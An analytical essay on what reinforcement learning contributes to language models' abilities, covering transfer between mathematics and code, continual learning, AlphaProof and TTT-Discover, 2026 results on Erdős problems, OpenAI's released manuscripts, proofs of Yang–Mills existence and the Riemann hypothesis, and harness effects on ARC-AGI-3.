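Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* raises a related doubt about long tasks. It says that models write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in current training, while more ambitious tasks would require 1 million to 100 million. It infers from OpenAI's description of Deep Research, a product that writes reports from web sources, that RL made the model better at the separate steps, such as browsing, while prompting and longer running times joined them together. If that is right, a model's success on long tasks doesn't show that it was trained on their final outcome.

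### The bet on transfer

According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that they won't need to train models on every kind of work. A model that has practiced millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments might learn general ways to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills. It could then do work it has never practiced, such as running a business.

Some skills transfer from programming to mathematics. Absolute Zero's exercises contained only programs, yet training on them raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model. Training on code does not reliably have this effect, since models trained with RL on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

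Cheng and colleagues also found mixed results in the opposite direction, from mathematics to other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not all of its other results. Training on written solutions instead of rewards did more damage, especially to Gemma, which got worse on every test outside mathematics.

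Coverage also rose on one task and fell on another. On BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which RL changes how often a language model chooses each of its strategies. Suppose the language model tries exhaustive search on a new problem 50% of the time, algebra 30% and drawing a diagram 20%. If training on related problems has favored search and algebra equally, the language model stops drawing diagrams, and search rises to 62.5% and algebra to 37.5%. It then gets better at the new problem if algebra solves it, but can no longer solve it if only a diagram works.

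They also compared actual solutions to 240 questions. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterward. Yet 12.7% of its responses after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

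Such experiments involve one or two subjects instead of thousands of environments, so they test the laboratories' bet only indirectly. They suggest that variety matters more than the number of tasks, because training on a narrow set can suppress an approach that other tasks require. Patel's own evidence against the bet is weak. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on, and admits that he may be reading too much into it.

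### Learning after release

If simulated tasks can't teach everything, the alternative is to learn from real work. Patel points out that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users and currently does little to improve the model. The habits of a particular company, and the mistakes a model tends to make there, show up only when the model is in use. The model can keep notes in its context during a long job, and Patel concedes that a large enough context might hold the six months of experience that a new employee needs to become useful. But these lessons don't accumulate from one job to the next unless training puts them into the model's parameters.

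Sutton and his Oak Lab cofounder Khurram Javed object to synthetic data for a related reason. Their big world hypothesis, as Sequoia Capital summarizes it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Unlike a simulator of Go, which is complete, a copy of Slack leaves out the colleagues who use it. This is a good argument against relying on simulation alone, but the transfer from invented programs to mathematics suggests that practice in an imperfect simulator can still be useful.

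One technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with a method he and his colleagues have developed, but according to Interconnects, continual learning in large language models would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough.

The newsletter also questions whether people should want it. Social media feeds already learn continuously from their users, and a more capable system that learned from private conversations could influence people far more strongly. The newsletter favors models that remember earlier conversations without changing their parameters, or personal models that learn on the user's own device.

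## 2026: what results on unsolved problems show

Unsolved problems are the natural test of whether RL can take models beyond human data, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has found. But a model may also find a new solution by combining ideas from its pre-training, with RL adding little. Two systems with published methods, AlphaProof and TTT-Discover, show how RL can lead a model to a solution it doesn't find at first. The most striking results of 2026 came from closed models, whose makers have published much less about the training.

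### Practice on variants of a problem

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained it by RL, using a search modeled on AlphaZero's in which each move is a proof step (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Lean rejects invalid steps and detects when a proof is complete.

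AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements, some of them easy, because theorem proving has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. Hubert and colleagues used a system based on Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A faulty translation can still be useful, because AlphaProof can try to prove either the statement or its negation. The network had already learned from human proofs, so it could prove some of the easier statements and earn its first rewards from them.

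When a problem remains too hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on them before returning to the original. If the task is to prove an inequality for every whole number n, a variant might fix n at 3, weaken the bound or add an assumption. The network can get rewards from these easier variants when it gets none from the original, and what it learns changes which steps it tries on the original. Guided exploration also makes the first success easier to reach, but it needs part of a human solution.

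AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, giving the two systems a combined score at the silver-medal level. According to Google DeepMind (2024), people first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The problems were new, so the model couldn't have memorized the solutions. But people had already solved them, so the result is better evidence about hard exploration than about going beyond what humans know.

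### Training on one open problem

In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied RL to one open problem at a time. In their method, TTT-Discover, a language model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and RL adjusts the model before it tries again. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters OpenAI has released, and reported that each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

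The first reward is easy to earn because solutions are scored on a scale. For code that runs on graphics chips, the reward is one divided by the running time in seconds, so any program that works earns something. A program that takes 2 milliseconds earns 500 and one that takes 1.9 earns about 526, so training can favor the faster one. In programming contests the reward is the test score, and in an analysis of single-cell biological data it is one divided by the mean squared error.

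Ordinary RL trains a model to raise its average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Suppose one model always scores 0.8, while another has a 1% chance of scoring 1.0 on each attempt and otherwise scores 0.5. The first has the better average, but the second has a 63% chance of producing a perfect solution within 100 attempts. TTT-Discover therefore uses a training objective that favors the best attempts, and the model doesn't have to remain good at other problems.

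Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new best results on almost all the problems they tried, including a tighter bound for a math problem posed by Paul Erdős and graphics-chip code up to twice as fast as the previous best. Their method also beat ThetaEvolve, an earlier system, with the same model and compute. That comparison doesn't show how much RL contributed, because ThetaEvolve can also train its model during the search. But the starting model is public, so anyone can test RL's contribution by giving that model the same number of attempts without training.

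*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which proposes high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the complete solutions. In one task, packing irregular shapes, each solution is a full program that the verifier compiles and scores. Dividing the work this way assumes that the larger model already has most of the necessary knowledge and that the system mainly has to learn what to try next.

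Both methods rely on a score that shows whether an attempt was better than the last one. An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so AlphaProof trains on easier statements instead.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

AI companies rarely include failures in their announcements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports a test of models on a fixed list of open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogs the questions Erdős posed or popularized, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean.

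GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. The models could use tools and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet. Nobody had published a solution to any of the conjectures when the researchers made the list in August.

Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought Astra's total to five.

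| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Coloring graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in graph theory | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

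Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

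This is strong evidence that an AI system can produce solutions that nobody had written down. It also avoids a weakness of the pass@k studies, because a model can't guess a long Lean proof the way it can guess a whole-number answer. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts will need time to judge how new these are.

The main test produced two solutions for about $20,000, while all attempts together produced five for more than $220,000, roughly 11 times as much. Astra never solved 63 of the problems, 56 of which it attempted two to five times each. A problem with a 20% success rate still has about a 50% chance of going unsolved in three attempts, so some of these may be within Astra's reach.

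A model can also have a correct idea but fail to meet the Lean requirement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had resolved in May. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and said an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some are partial, so the ratio of families to problems, about 9%,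 isn't a success rate.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawal to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

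OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says such claims remain unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, many of them through OpenAI's release (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Astra solved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's tests, so other efforts solved at least 12. OpenAI's additional solutions could be due to a better model, more computing or the freedom to write proofs in ordinary language.

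Much of the solution to an open problem may already be in print. In August OpenAI announced ten advances by an early version of Astra, saying that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting advances used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. Epoch AI spent about $44,000 per solution. The problems differ, and Epoch AI's figure includes the cost of every failure, while OpenAI's may not.

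### Older methods taken further

On October 26 OpenAI claimed another group of results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists, who checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the result on November 10. But they said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

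In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit disputes what the result achieves, pointing out that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless other methods also establish the properties of the theory it produces. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. A similar question arose over OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

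The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge developed the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it on November 20. Its Lean code is about 17 million lines long. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organization that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

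Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work with whole numbers. He says Claude then worked out how far to extend his construction, and he wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). So a person supplied at least part of the direction, much as a human opening does in guided training.

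The Yang–Mills proof also extends earlier work, a program that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that its solution is far off. This contrast resembles the results of the small experiments, in which RL taught models to combine skills they already had but rarely supplied a missing one. However, two proofs and one expert's guess are not enough evidence to establish that RL has such a limit.

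### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge. It puts a model in simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to find out what its actions do. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

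The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
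| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both harnesses use the same model, so its training can't explain the difference in scores. At the low setting, changing the harness added 80 points. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Models can only be compared fairly on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This very large improvement must come from differences between the models, such as their pre-training, RL or both.

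Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and the max setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, and it rarely wasted moves once it understood a game. RL in many interactive environments could have taught Astra how to investigate a new one, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training to test that explanation. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real-world situations.

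### What RL contributed

Researchers at the laboratories do give RL part of the credit. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in an internal test. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the company attributed the result to general-purpose RL combined with a great deal of computing at the time of use. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same RL system had helped train an agent product and a model for programming contests. Another OpenAI researcher, quoted by Simon Willison, stressed that the model could think for hours, compared with seconds for o1, and credited recently developed techniques.

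For Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, RL and alignment together. These are the company's own accounts, and none of them measures how much each part added. They also don't show whether RL taught the model new ways to reason or made it reliable enough to work for hours with the ones it already had.

At least four things could explain a solution to an open problem, and each calls for a different comparison.

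| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Better pre-training | The same RL applied to an older and a newer base model |
| RL | The model before and after RL, with equal attempts, tokens and tools |
| More attempts | The same model with small and large budgets |
| Surrounding software | The same model in different harnesses |

The published results partly cover the last two rows. Epoch AI's extra attempts show that a larger budget helps, and ARC Prize's tests show how much the software matters. The results don't compare the closed models before and after RL, and outsiders can't make that comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the earlier versions.

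Problem 74 would be a good first test for the model from before RL. Astra solved it in all six attempts, which puts its success rate above 60% with 95% confidence. If the earlier model failed 1,000 times under the same conditions, its rate would be below about 0.3%, so RL would have made a solution at least 200 times more likely. That would be much better evidence of expansion than the solution alone. If the earlier model succeeded even a few times, the result would favor the sharpening view.

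Astra's successes on this problem cost about $160 on average. At that rate, a thousand attempts would cost about $160,000. It would be cheaper to use Qu's test, giving the earlier model the opening steps of Astra's proof and measuring how often it can finish.

In such a test, an earlier version that has never practiced with Lean or other tools might fail because it can't use them, so it should get some worked examples or brief fine-tuning on their use. It should also get the same total number of tokens as the trained model, since RL tends to make chains of thought longer. Even then, the result would cover only problems that the trained model can solve. To find out whether RL had made any problems harder, the researchers would also need to include ones that the trained model fails.
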